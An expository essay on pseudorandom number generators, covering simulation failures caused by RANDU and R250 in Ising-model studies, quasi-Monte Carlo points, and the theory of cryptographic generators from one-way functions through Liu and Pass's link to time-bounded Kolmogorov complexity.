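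Neither the long period nor a secret seed of any length makes the Mersenne Twister secure. Matsumoto warns on the *Mersenne Twister Home Page* that the generator is not cryptographically secure "as is", and Python's documentation, in Debian's copy of *random.rst*, warns against using it for security purposes. If an online card room seeded its generator with 19,937 perfectly random bits, the search through seeds would fail, but a player who had watched enough deals could still predict the next ones.

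### Low complexity is no guide to quality

The Mersenne Twister's output is nowhere near random, as its low Kolmogorov complexity shows. But the same is true of every generator with a short seed, so this measure doesn't distinguish the Mersenne Twister from the others.

Ranking generators by complexity puts them in the wrong order. An example generator from a 1980s draft of the C standard has 31 bits of state. Matsumoto and colleagues show that its odd and even numbers alternate, and that points plotted from it in a cube form a visible lattice. A generator that encrypts consecutive integers with AES needs a 128-bit key and a 128-bit counter, and nobody knows a practical way to tell its output from chance without the key. The Mersenne Twister can have 19,937 bits of random state, in which case its long outputs have by far the highest complexity of the three. However, it fails a test that takes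 seconds to run and that the AES generator passes.

The complexity of the starting state is no better as a guide to the quality of the output. A state in which one bit is 1 and the rest are 0 can be described in about fifteen bits, enough to give the position of the 1. The generator does badly from such a state, and Le Floc'h (2021) reports in *Entropy of Mersenne-Twisters* that it may need more than 700,000 numbers before 0s and 1s balance. The ordinary seeding formula also produces states with very short descriptions, a 32-bit seed and one line of arithmetic, but the output from these normally looks fine from the start.

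The time-bounded complexity K^t, which limits running time to t, also fails to distinguish the three generators, because it is small for all of them as long as t leaves time to run the generator. They differ in how much work it takes to recover a short description from the output. For the Mersenne Twister, a well-known algorithm can do this from 40,000 bits of output.

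## Simulations that went wrong with good generators

The Monte Carlo method estimates the average of a function f over a square, a cube or a space of many dimensions by evaluating f at n random points and taking the mean. If the points are truly random, the typical error is σ/√n, where σ, the standard deviation of f, measures how much its values vary. One more correct decimal digit therefore requires a hundred times as many points. Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, points out that this error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, whereas classical methods of integration get much worse.

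The points only have to give the right mean for the one or few functions the user cares about, and a very compressible sequence can do that. For example, the average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the thousand evenly spaced points 0.0005, 0.0015, … 0.9995 give 0.33333325. A thousand random points would typically be off by about 0.009, roughly a hundred thousand times the error of the evenly spaced points.

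The σ/√n error also hides defects. If a pattern in the generator shifts the mean by an amount b, nobody will notice until n is well above (σ/b)². Vattulainen (1994), in *New Tests of Random Numbers for Simulations in Physical Systems*, compares a fairly good generator to a fifteenth-century compass, which often brought a ship close enough to its destination to finish the trip using local knowledge. As computers got faster, physicists could use a much larger n, and defects that had never mattered began to produce wrong answers with small error bars.

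### RANDU

IBM's mainframes once came with a generator called RANDU, which multiplies the last number by 65539 and keeps the remainder modulo 2^31:

x_{k+1} = 65539 · x_k mod 2^31.

Dividing by 2^31 turns each x into a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 2^16 + 3, which makes multiplication fast on a binary machine but has an unfortunate square:

65539² = 2^32 + 6 · 2^16 + 9 = 2^32 + 6 · 65539 − 9.

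Since 2^32 is a multiple of 2^31, it disappears from the remainder, which leaves

x_{k+2} = 6x_{k+1} − 9x_k mod 2^31.

Let u, v and w be three successive outputs between 0 and 1. Then 9u − 6v + w is always a whole number from −5 to 9, so the triples, plotted as points in a cube, all lie on fifteen parallel planes. Young (2013), in *Randu*, starts from the seed 314159 and gets 0.58781, 0.52555 and 0.86299, for which 9u − 6v + w equals 3.

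Averages over single outputs are still accurate. Young notes that the mean of the k-th powers comes out close to 1/(k + 1), as it should. But averages over triples can be wrong. For example, the function cos 2π(9u − 6v + w) averages 0 over the cube, but it equals 1 at every point that RANDU produces, so the estimate is 1 however many points the program takes. This function is contrived to make the error as large as possible, but less contrived functions can also give wrong estimates if they vary between one plane and the next. Simulations often use three numbers at a time, for instance to place a particle in space.

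RANDU is an extreme case of a general defect. In *Random Numbers Fall Mainly in the Planes*, Marsaglia (1968) proved that if a generator multiplies by a constant and keeps the remainder modulo m, its successive blocks of n outputs, plotted as points, lie on fewer than (n! · m)^(1/n) parallel planes (hyperplanes if n is above 3). No choice of multiplier or seed avoids this. For triples with RANDU's modulus, the limit is about 2,344 planes, but RANDU's triples lie on only fifteen, far fewer than a better multiplier would give. Marsaglia compared the spacing of the points to that of atoms in a perfect crystal, and worried that twenty years of simulations might contain unrecognised bad results.

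Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, ran four present-day programs thirty times with each of seven generators, one of which used RANDU's constants. With that generator, a simulated epidemic peaked at a different height and time than with the other six, which agreed with one another. A program that learns to read handwritten digits got 94.4 per cent right instead of about 97.5. Another program, which learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, earned one point per time step, up to 500. It averaged 9 points with RANDU's constants and around 300 with the best generators. But a second digit-reading program, written in C++, showed no significant difference between generators, so the damage evidently depends on the program as well as the numbers.

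Antunes concludes that generators above a certain quality are interchangeable for most purposes. The pole-balancing task is an exception, since two better generators of RANDU's type scored only about 72. Thirty runs can reveal only errors that are large compared with the variation between runs. Finding smaller errors takes a much more precise simulation and, ideally, a problem whose exact answer is known.

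### A magnet with a known answer

The Ising model is a simplified magnet made of a grid of sites, each with a spin that points up or down. Two neighbouring spins contribute −1 to the energy if they agree and +1 if they disagree. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so low temperatures favour agreement and high temperatures allow almost any arrangement. At a critical temperature in between, about 2.269 for a large two-dimensional grid, patches of all sizes appear in which the spins agree.

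Physicists want averages over all arrangements, such as the mean energy and the specific heat, which reflects how much the energy fluctuates. A 16 × 16 grid has 2^256 arrangements, so a program has to sample them. But in 1969 Arthur Ferdinand and Michael Fisher worked out the exact averages for the two-dimensional model on finite grids, so anyone can check a simulation against their values.

The traditional Metropolis algorithm considers one spin at a time and decides at random whether to flip it. This is slow near the critical temperature, where large patches take a long time to turn over. Ulli Wolff's algorithm of 1989 flips whole patches:

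1. Pick a spin at random to start a cluster, and list its neighbours that point the same way as candidates.
2. Take a candidate off the list and draw a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below P = 1 − e^(−2/T), add the candidate to the cluster and put its own agreeing neighbours on the list.
3. When the list is empty, flip every spin in the cluster and start again.

At the critical temperature P is about 0.586, and the average cluster on a 16 × 16 grid has about 140 spins.

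Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong tried this algorithm with five generators and published the results in *Monte Carlo simulations* (1992). Duncan Murdoch summarised their letter for a Usenet group in *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?* (1993). The crudest of the five, CONG, multiplies by 16807 and keeps the remainder modulo 2^31 − 1. R250 is a shift-register generator, which XORs two earlier words:

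x_n = x_{n−103} ⊕ x_{n−250}.

R1279 does the same with the words 1,063 and 1,279 places back. The third generator, SWC, is a subtract-with-carry generator, which subtracts one earlier number from another and carries any borrowed 1 into the next step. The fourth combines SWC with a simple arithmetic sequence.

Each combination had five to ten runs of ten million updates. With the Wolff algorithm, CONG came within one standard error of the exact values for energy and specific heat. The other four generators each missed at least one of these values by 3 to 100 standard errors. With the Metropolis algorithm, CONG was wrong by more than 13 standard errors, while R250 and SWC did well. Ferrenberg and colleagues also tried the Swendsen–Wang algorithm, which divides the whole grid into clusters at each step. CONG did well again, but R250 missed by 6 standard errors and SWC by 4.

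Coddington (1993), in *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation*, repeated the experiment with more generators and 25 runs of each. For four of the generators, the table gives the error in the specific heat as a multiple of the standard error. He counted anything beyond 3.3 as a failure. Truly random numbers would produce an error that large less than once in a thousand tests. A sweep updates each site about once.

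| Generator | Sweeps per run | Metropolis | Swendsen–Wang | Wolff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R250 | 1 million | 0.2 | −2.3 | −70.1 |
| SWC | 1 million | 1.1 | 2.3 | 13.5 |
| CONG | 10 million | 4.9 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| DRAND48 | 50 million (Swendsen–Wang: 10 million) | −2.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

CONG passed at one million sweeps but failed at ten million. Coddington attributes the failure to CONG's period, because ten million sweeps use about two billion numbers, roughly as many as CONG produces before it repeats. DRAND48 is a generator of the same type with a 48-bit modulus and a much longer period.

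Coddington objects that Ferrenberg and colleagues were too generous in calling their generators good. Marsaglia had already criticised shift registers, and nobody had published any tests of SWC. The objection is weaker for R250. *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, a comment on the letter, reports that statistical and bit-level tests had found no particular weakness in R250, whereas plots of CONG's output showed a periodic pattern. CONG nevertheless gave the right answer. *Random Number Generators* (2009) recalls that this shocked physicists, who until then had trusted any generator that passed the standard tests.

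### Why R250 and the Wolff algorithm don't mix

Mertens and Bauke (2004), in *Entropy of Pseudo Random Number Generators*, trace the error to the way a cluster ends. A cluster stops growing when the list of candidates runs out, which usually happens after unusually many rejections. A rejection means that r was large, so the last random numbers used before a cluster ends tend to be larger than average. This is not a fault in the generator, since the same would happen with truly random numbers, because the numbers themselves determine when the cluster stops.

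R250 computes the next numbers from the earlier ones, so they are affected in a way that truly random numbers would not be. For simplicity, suppose that P is 1/2, so that only the top bit of each number matters and a 1 means rejection, and that 60 per cent of the top bits near the end of a cluster are 1s. When R250 XORs two such bits, the result is 1 with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 instead of 0.5. The next cluster therefore gets too few rejections and grows too large.

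In *Physical Tests for Random Numbers in Simulations*, Vattulainen, Ala-Nissila and Kankaala (1994) found that R250's clusters were about half a spin too large on average. The magnitude of the energy per spin was 1.45509 instead of 1.45312, an error of about 0.14 per cent, or 28 standard errors.

CONG avoids the problem because it multiplies by a large number. Old values from only 1/16807 of the range produce new values across the entire range, so knowing that the last number was above 0.586 gives almost no information about the next. Mertens and Bauke confirmed this explanation by multiplying the output rule of a poor additive generator by 3, which made the errors much smaller, and then by 5, which almost eliminated them.

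The error also depends on the size of the grid. Shchur and Blöte, in *Cluster Monte Carlo*, found that it is largest when the average cluster has about as many spins as the generator's longer lag, which for R250 means a grid about 22 sites wide. They had earlier simulated grids more than 256 sites wide with the same recurrence and seen nothing wrong. They also found a simple check, which is to rerun the simulation with 1 − x in place of every random number x. With truly random numbers, this makes no statistical difference. With R250, it makes the top bits at the end of a cluster mostly 0s. XORing two of them gives too many 0s, which now mean rejection, so the clusters come out too small and the error changes sign.

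Kolmogorov complexity is no better a guide here than it was for the Mersenne Twister. Ferrenberg and colleagues used CONG to fill R250's 250 starting words, so both generators ran from a 31-bit seed and their outputs had nearly the same complexity. The simulation's accuracy depended on whether the regularity in the numbers affected the Wolff algorithm's decisions.

### Tests that resemble the application

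Murdoch quotes the letter's conclusion that users must test an algorithm together with its generator, "_regardless_ of the tests which the generator has passed". The reason, according to Vattulainen, is that every generator fails some tests, so a user can only try to make sure that the simulation isn't one of them. (A wrong simulation is in effect a test that the generator has failed, as the next section explains.) Vattulainen therefore designed tests that resemble the calculations physicists do.

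One of these tests, which he developed with Ala-Nissila and Kankaala, runs the Ising model itself but measures how long successive energies stay correlated. R250 gets this correlation time wrong by about 8 per cent, a much larger error than in the energy. A second test simulates a million random walks of 1,000 steps each on a plane and counts how many end in each quarter. R250 clearly fails, but R1279, whose longer lag exceeds the length of the walk, passes.

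The third test, the n-block test, involves no physics. It averages n successive numbers, records 1 if the average is at least one half and 0 otherwise, and checks over many blocks whether 1s and 0s are equally common. R250 begins to fail at n = 251, give or take one. A block of 251 is the shortest that contains an output and both numbers it was computed from. The XOR of these three numbers is zero, so their top bits must be 000, 011, 101 or 110, and three of those four cases have more 1s than 0s. A test of only single numbers or pairs cannot detect this, because any two of the three bits are independent.

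Vattulainen and colleagues also found that using only every third number from R250 brings the energy back to 1.45302, within the statistical error. Using every second number doesn't help, and the algebra shows why. If we apply R250's rule to both terms on its right-hand side, x_{n−353} appears twice and cancels, leaving

x_n = x_{n−206} ⊕ x_{n−500}.

Both distances are twice the original ones, so every second number obeys exactly the old rule.

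A generator that passes a physical test can still fail in a different simulation. Coddington thought a congruential generator with a large modulus, such as DRAND48, would be adequate for most applications. *Systematic errors due to linear congruential random-number generators with the Swendsen-Wang algorithm* reports errors when such generators, with modulus 2^48, supplied the random numbers for simulations of a three-dimensional Ising model. One measured quantity was off by 3 per cent on a grid 128 sites wide and by 21 per cent on one 256 wide, but by only 0.2 per cent on one 192 wide. Coddington had warned that outputs of these generators are correlated when they are a power of two apart. These correlations probably caused the larger errors, since 128 and 256 are powers of two and 192 is not.

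His other advice, to run every simulation with at least two very different generators and compare the results, has held up better. Many physicists also start with a case they can solve exactly, as *Properties of the quantum vacuum in non-abelian gauge theories* (2026) does before it turns to harder ones. Such checks apply only to the software used to run them. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, copied the complete internal state of a generator called Philox between software libraries and found that the version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, could not reproduce the reference output. A check made with one version of Philox may therefore not carry over to another, although this difference doesn't make PyTorch's numbers worse.

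### Points more even than chance

Random points form clumps and leave gaps, which cause much of the error in Monte Carlo estimates. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use points that avoid them. The simplest example is the van der Corput sequence, whose nth term is n written in binary, with the digits reversed and placed after the point. The number 1 becomes 0.1, or 1/2; 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 1/4; 3 is 11 and becomes 0.11, or 3/4. The sequence continues with 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, always filling in the gaps. Halton's points extend this to several dimensions, with base 2 for the first coordinate, base 3 for the second, base 5 for the third and so on. Ilya Sobol's points use base 2 for every coordinate but combine the digits differently for each.

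A few lines of code can print any of these sequences without a seed, so their complexity is about as low as it can be. Their pattern is visible in a plot, and Bertrand and colleagues note that such sequences fail the usual tests of randomness. They nevertheless estimate many integrals better than random numbers do.

In one dimension the reason takes two lines. Let F_n(x) be the fraction of the n points that are at or below x. For perfectly even points it would equal x. If f is smooth, integration by parts gives the exact error of the estimate, a formula that Bansal and Jiang (2024), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause*, take as their starting point:

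error = ∫ (x − F_n(x)) f′(x) dx, from 0 to 1.

Let D*_n, the star discrepancy, be the largest gap between F_n(x) and x, and let V(f) be the integral of |f′(x)|, the total amount by which f goes up and down. Then

|error| ≤ D*_n · V(f).

This is the Koksma–Hlawka bound. It also holds in s dimensions, where D*_n is the largest gap between the volume of a box with one corner at the origin and the fraction of the points inside it, and V(f) is a more complicated measure of variation named after Hardy and Krause. For random points D*_n shrinks like 1/√n, but for the first n points of a good low-discrepancy sequence it shrinks like (log n)^s/n.

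The bound separates the quality of the points from the difficulty of the function, but it is often useless for predicting the error. With ten dimensions and a million points, (log n)^s/n is far above 1, although D*_n can never exceed 1. Owen says nobody sees errors that large in practice. He compared slightly randomised Sobol points with ordinary Monte Carlo on five functions from science and engineering, using 10,240 evaluations per method. On a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, the typical error was about 530 times smaller with Sobol points. On the position of a robot arm, Sobol points reduced the error by less than a factor of two, though the advantage grew to a factor of 24 with 512 times as many points.

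Rapidly varying functions are harder. For sin(kx), the standard deviation hardly depends on k, but V(f) grows in proportion to k. Bansal and Jiang conclude that random points do better once k is larger than about √n, or 100 for ten thousand points. Their method starts with n² random points and repeatedly splits them into evenly spread halves until there are n sets of n points. The error for sin(kx) is then about √k/n, apart from logarithmic factors, which is smaller than the error from random points until k is about as large as n.

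Low-discrepancy points are the wrong choice for studying random fluctuations. Of a thousand random points between 0 and 1, about 100 fall below 0.1, but the number typically varies by 9 or 10 from one set to the next. The first thousand van der Corput numbers include 101 below 0.1, and the next thousand include exactly 100. A simulation of radioactive decay that used them would give the right average count but almost none of the variation.

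The order of the points also causes trouble. Van der Corput numbers alternate between the upper and lower halves of the interval, so two successive numbers are never both below 1/2, as *Quasi Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2018) observes. A walker who steps right for a number of at least 1/2 and left otherwise would go back and forth between two places, whereas a random walker is typically about √n steps away after n steps. The Wolff algorithm would do no better, because each of its decisions depends on the earlier ones. *Langevin Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2023) therefore also requires that, in a sequence driving such a chain of steps, the blocks of d successive numbers fill the d-dimensional cube evenly for every d.

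Even for plain integrals, using a fixed set of evenly spread points deprives users of the usual error bar. With random points, they can estimate the standard deviation σ from the sampled values and use σ/√n as the error bar. With fixed points, that formula no longer describes the error, and running the program again gives the same answer. Owen's solution scrambles the digits of the Sobol points at random, in a way that keeps them evenly spread, and repeats this about ten times. The differences between the ten answers show how large the error is. In practice, an ordinary pseudo-random generator supplies the random numbers for the scrambling.

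## A generator that no fast test can tell from chance

Physicists who choose a generator by testing it can never rule out that their own simulation is a test it fails. In 1982 Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao addressed this problem by defining a kind of generator that passes every test a computer can finish in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has thought of yet. They showed how to build one from a computation that is hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that such computations exist.

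### Acceptance rates

A test, for this purpose, is a program D that reads N bits and answers yes or no. It may toss coins of its own. Let G be a generator that expands a seed s of k bits into N bits, where N is at most a fixed power of k, and let r stand for N tosses of a fair coin. G is a cryptographic generator if, for every D that runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of k steps), the difference

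|Pr[D(G(s)) = yes] − Pr[D(r) = yes]|

is negligible. This means that for every power k^c, the difference is below 1/k^c once k is large enough. The first probability is over random seeds and the second over coin tosses. A test for which the difference is not negligible is a distinguisher.

Someone with polynomial time can detect a difference as small as 1/k^c by collecting about k^(2c) strings, but no sample of polynomial size is large enough to reveal a negligible difference.

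The definition compares rates, so unlike Kolmogorov's and Martin-Löf's definitions, it does not apply to any single string. For example, a program that answers yes only to G's output for the seed 314159 is not a distinguisher, because a random seed of 1,000 bits has almost no chance of being 314159.

Shen uses the definition to explain why compression programs fail on such output. Checking whether gzip shortens a file is a fast test. Gzip fails to shorten nearly all strings of coin tosses, so it must also fail to shorten nearly all of the generator's outputs.

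### Squaring modulo 253

Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub proposed a simple candidate in the 1980s. Their generator uses a number M, the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. It takes a starting number and repeatedly squares it, keeping only the remainder modulo M each time. It outputs 1 if that remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

With the primes 11 and 23, M is 253. The seed 5 gives the starting square 25, and then come

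119, 246, 49, 124, 196, 213, 82, 146, 64, 48, 27, 223, 141, 147, 104, 190, 174, 169, 225, 25,

after which the sequence repeats. The output is 10100100001111000111, with ten 1s and ten 0s. This toy is useless in practice because it has only 55 starting squares (leaving out multiples of 11 and 23), but a real user would choose primes of about 300 digits.

The security comes from the difficulty of running the generator backwards. Modulo 253, the number 119 has four square roots: 25, 113, 140 and 228. Only 25 is itself a square, so 25 must have been the previous state. Someone who knows the primes can find it quickly. Divided by 11, 119 leaves 9, and 9³ leaves 3. Divided by 23, it leaves 4, and 4⁶ leaves 2. The only number below 253 that leaves 3 and 2 is 25. (The exponents are a quarter of the prime plus one, which is why the primes must leave a remainder of 3.)

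For anyone who doesn't know the primes, finding square roots is as hard as factoring M. Someone with a fast program for square roots could square 113 and run the program on the result, 119. The program receives only 119, not the root they started from, so about half the time it returns 25 or 228. If it returns 25, then 113 − 25 = 88 shares the factor 11 with 253.

The generator outputs only whether each state is odd, so an attacker might guess these bits without finding whole square roots. Two of the four roots of 119 are odd and two are even, so knowing that the state is 119 does not determine whether the previous one was odd. Cryptographers have proved that any fast program that guesses this bit correctly noticeably more than half the time can be turned into a fast program for factoring M. It remains to show that a generator whose bits no fast program can guess also passes every other fast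 test.

### From distinguishing to predicting

Yao proved that a generator passes all fast tests if and only if no fast program can predict its next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. One direction is easy to prove. If a program predicts some bit of G's output correctly 51 per cent of the time, a test can run that program and answer yes when the prediction matches the actual bit. The test answers yes to 51 per cent of G's outputs and exactly half of the strings of coin tosses. The Mersenne Twister fails such a test because a program can compute its later output from its earlier output.

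The other direction uses a hybrid argument. Suppose D answers yes to G's output more often than to coin tosses, by a margin ε. (If it does so less often, we swap yes and no.) Let H_i be a string whose first i bits come from G and whose other N − i bits are coin tosses, and let p_i be the probability that D answers yes to it. H_0 is all coin tosses and H_N is all output from G, so p_N − p_0 = ε. There are N steps from p_0 to p_N, so at least one step, from p_{i−1} to p_i, is an increase of at least ε/N.

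H_{i−1} and H_i differ only at bit i, which is a coin toss in the first string and G's own bit in the second. This makes it possible to turn D into a predictor for that bit:

1. Take the first i − 1 bits of an output of G.
2. Toss a coin for bit i and call the result c. Toss more coins to fill the remaining places.
3. Run D on the whole string. If it answers yes, predict c. If it answers no, predict the opposite of c.

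Let a be the probability that D answers yes when bit i is the correct one, and b the probability when it is the wrong one. Then p_i = a, and p_{i−1} = (a + b)/2, because a coin toss is correct half the time. The predictor succeeds if c is correct and D answers yes, or if c is wrong and D answers no. The probability of this is

a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2 = 1/2 + p_i − p_{i−1},

which is at least 1/2 + ε/N. The predictor doesn't need to know which i is best, because a randomly chosen i has an average advantage of exactly ε/N.

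If D's margin is ten percentage points on strings of a million bits, the predictor built from it is right about 50.00001 per cent of the time. This advantage is small, but it is not negligible, because N is only a power of k. So if every fast predictor's advantage is negligible, no fast distinguisher exists. The argument also works from the other end of the string, so it covers the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, whose proof concerns predicting the previous bit.

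Hybrids also show that a generator that adds a single bit can be used to produce many. If G turns k bits into k + 1, a program can output one of those bits, use the other k as the next seed, and repeat this for any number of rounds N. A distinguisher with margin ε for N rounds would give one with margin at least ε/N for a single round.

### One-way functions are enough

Factoring is one of several problems that generators could be based on. A function f is one-way if a program can compute it in polynomial time but no polynomial-time program can invert it with more than a negligible chance of success. To invert f, a program is given f(x) for a random x and must find any input that gives the same output. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as the best-known sources of candidate one-way functions.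 Quantum computers could break the candidates based on the first two.

If f is also a permutation, so that every string of n bits is the output for exactly one input, a generator takes one line. Its seed consists of two random strings of n bits, s and h, and its output is

f(s), h, and the parity of the bits of s at the places where h has a 1.

For example, if s is 1011 and h is 0110, the last bit is the parity of the second and third bits of s, which are 0 and 1, so it is 1. Because f is a permutation, f(s) and h together are as random as 2n coin tosses, and only the last bit could distinguish the generator's output from chance. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who can guess that bit from the rest noticeably better than half the time can also recover s from f(s), which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

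Most one-way functions are not permutations, so some outputs may be much more common than others, and a test could detect the imbalance. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby solved this problem with hash functions, which extract nearly uniform bits from unevenly distributed strings. They proved that any one-way function yields a cryptographic generator. The full proof appeared in 1999, ten years after a preliminary version.

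One-way functions are also necessary, because a cryptographic generator is itself a one-way function of its seed. Anyone who could quickly recover the seed from an output could tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Proving that a single cryptographic generator exists would therefore prove that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast program could find the seed bit by bit. Whether P differs from NP is still an open question, so the existence of one-way functions also remains unproved.

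### A simulation is also a test

A fast simulation that uses random bits and returns a number must exceed any given threshold almost equally often whether its bits come from a cryptographic generator with a random seed or from coin tosses. If the result exceeded some threshold 60 per cent of the time with the generator but 50 per cent of the time with coin tosses, then running the simulation and checking the result against that threshold would be a fast distinguisher, which the definition excludes.

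Replacing truly random bits with the generator's output also changes a simulation's average result by only a negligible amount, provided the results lie between 0 and 1. A test can run the simulation once and return yes with a probability equal to the result. Its rate of yes answers then equals the simulation's average, and that rate can differ only negligibly between the two sources of bits.

The argument rules out failures like R250's for a cryptographic generator. Suppose a program runs the Wolff simulation of a magnet and outputs "yes" if the energy per spin is above 1.4541 in magnitude, halfway between the correct value and the one R250 gives. This program distinguishes R250 from chance almost perfectly, although nobody designed the Wolff algorithm to test generators.

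The argument works even if nobody knows the right answer, which matters because people mostly run simulations to learn something they don't already know. The distinguisher can find a suitable threshold by running the simulation many times on its own coin tosses and many times on the generator with seeds it selects.

This argument is a better reason to trust a generator than any list of tests it has passed, but it has limits.

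The guarantee holds for a random seed that the simulation uses for nothing else. It means that the great majority of seeds will work, but not that any particular seed will. For a cipher, the seed must also be secret. Anthropic's security notice *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M* (August 2026) reports that the signing library jsrsasign seeded itself from a non-cryptographic generator when it ran in Node.js, which put its keys and signatures at risk.

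The definition also allows a simulation that uses the generator to fail on some rare starting configuration, provided that no fast program can find that configuration. Ruling out such failures takes a stronger assumption, which becomes important when a program must work without any coin flips, as in the primality tests of the next section.

"Polynomial time" and "negligible" describe what happens as seeds get longer, so they guarantee nothing about a 256-bit seed. In practice, people use generators built from ciphers such as AES, whose security nobody has derived from a one-way function. They trust these generators because all known attacks have failed.

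### The slow test that always works

With enough time, a test can tell any generator from chance. It runs G on all 2^k seeds and answers yes if one of the outputs matches the string being tested. It answers yes to every output of G, but to a string of N coin tosses with probability at most 2^(k−N). For the toy generator, at most 55 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, or about one in 19,000, are outputs.

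An attacker can sometimes do better than trying every seed. According to an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023), a circuit of size about 2^(4n/5) can invert any efficiently computable function of n bits. For a seed of 1,000 bits, that is still about 2^800 gates.

The slow test shows how a string can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still look random. The generator's code and seed together form a short program that produces the output, but no fast program can reliably tell whether such a program exists.

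If one-way permutations exist, a basic law of Kolmogorov complexity also fails under time limits. Without a limit, K(x, y) equals K(x) plus the complexity of y given x, up to a logarithmic term. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so x contains about as much information about y as y does about x. Now let f be a one-way permutation, s a random string of n bits, and y = f(s). A fast program can print the pair from s alone, so the pair has a time-bounded complexity of about n, as does y. If the law still held, a program of only about log n bits could quickly produce s from y. There are few programs that short, so an attacker could invert f by trying them all, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits this result to Longpré and Mocas. Without a time limit there is no contradiction, because "try every s until f(s) =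 y" is a short program.

Short programs are sometimes easier to find. The search engine in Silva's *The program is still there* (2026) recovered generating programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences. One was the centre column of Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells whose output looks chaotic. By Silva's measure, the first 500 bits of that column have a program of 74.5 bits. The general method, which Levin published in 1973, takes about 2^p · t steps to find a program of length p that runs for t steps. Silva's engine is faster because it exploits the structure of particular families of programs, but it misses programs outside them. Silva also proves that if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails to find short, fast programs for almost all the strings in some families, even though every string in those families has one.

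Shen concludes that randomness "may be in the eye of the beholder", since a sequence may look random only because our computing power is limited. Anyone who receives the seed sees at once that the sequence is simple. The phrase is apt if it isn't taken to mean that randomness is a matter of opinion. For a given programming language, K has the same value for everybody, and two observers with the same computers and the same information find it equally hard to estimate.

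### How hard it is to measure K^t

If t steps are enough to run the generator, the time-bounded complexity K^t is small for all its outputs and large for nearly all strings of coin tosses. A fast program that computed K^t for every string would therefore break every cryptographic generator. Researchers had known this since the early 2000s. Liu and Pass proved a much tighter connection:

One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average.

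The time limit t can be any polynomial in the string's length n that is at least (1 + ε)n for some fixed ε above 0. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every fast program, even one that tosses coins, gets K^t wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings of length n, once n is large enough. K^t can be mildly hard even if a fast program gets it right for 99.9 per cent of strings.

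By the counting argument, a program that always prints n is within d log n bits of K^t for all but about one string in n^d. Liu and Pass show that if K^t is mildly hard to compute exactly, it is also mildly hard to estimate to within d log n bits. A fast program that did slightly better than always printing n could therefore be used to break every one-way function.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, they start with a function that runs programs. Its input is a length ℓ and a string of n + c bits, where c is a constant large enough that every string of n bits has a program of n + c bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps and returns ℓ and the program's output. Anyone who could invert this function could find K^t(z) by looking for an input that gives (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first length for which the inversion succeeds is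 K^t(z).

The inverter might work only on typical outputs of the function, whereas z is a uniformly random string. But no z is much less likely to come from the function than from a uniform choice. If K^t(z) = w, a random input to the function specifies the length w with probability 1/(n + c) and a shortest program for z with probability at least 2^(−w), which is at least 2^(−n−c). The function therefore produces z with probability at least 2^(−n−c)/(n + c), compared with 2^(−n) for a uniform choice. The inverter's failure rate can grow by a factor of at most 2^c · (n + c), which is harmless if the original rate was small enough. This gives a function that is hard to invert at least some of the time, and by an older theorem of Yao's, many copies of it used together form a fully one-way function.

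The proof in the other direction must handle programs that compute K^t correctly for most strings but not all. The outputs of an ordinary generator are so rare that such a program could be wrong about all of them. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and loses hardly any of the seed's randomness. Suppose it turns n bits into n + 3 log n bits and never gives the same output twice. Its outputs then make up one in n³ of all strings of that length. A program that errs on fewer than one string in n⁴ must be right about most of these outputs, so it can tell them from coin tosses by their K^t. Liu and Pass show that any one-way function yields a generator close enough to this ideal.

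It would be better still to derive one-way functions from the assumption that P differs from NP. But that assumption implies only that some inputs are hard, and a cipher needs typical inputs to be hard. Liu and Pass point to a partial result by Shuichi Hirahara, who showed that if K^t is hard to approximate for some strings, then it is hard on average for programs that never err but may decline to answer. Their own theorem requires more, that K^t be hard on average even for programs that may err. Random logical formulas with 1,000 times as many clauses as variables show the difference. Almost none of them can be satisfied, so a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is almost always right, but nobody knows a fast program that never errs and rarely declines to answer.

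### The state of the question in 2026

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds compatible with what we know, ranging from one in which all NP problems are easy to one in which public-key cryptography is possible. One-way functions exist in the last two. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) write that we still don't know which world we live in. They place Liu and Pass's theorem in meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to measure the complexity of strings and functions.

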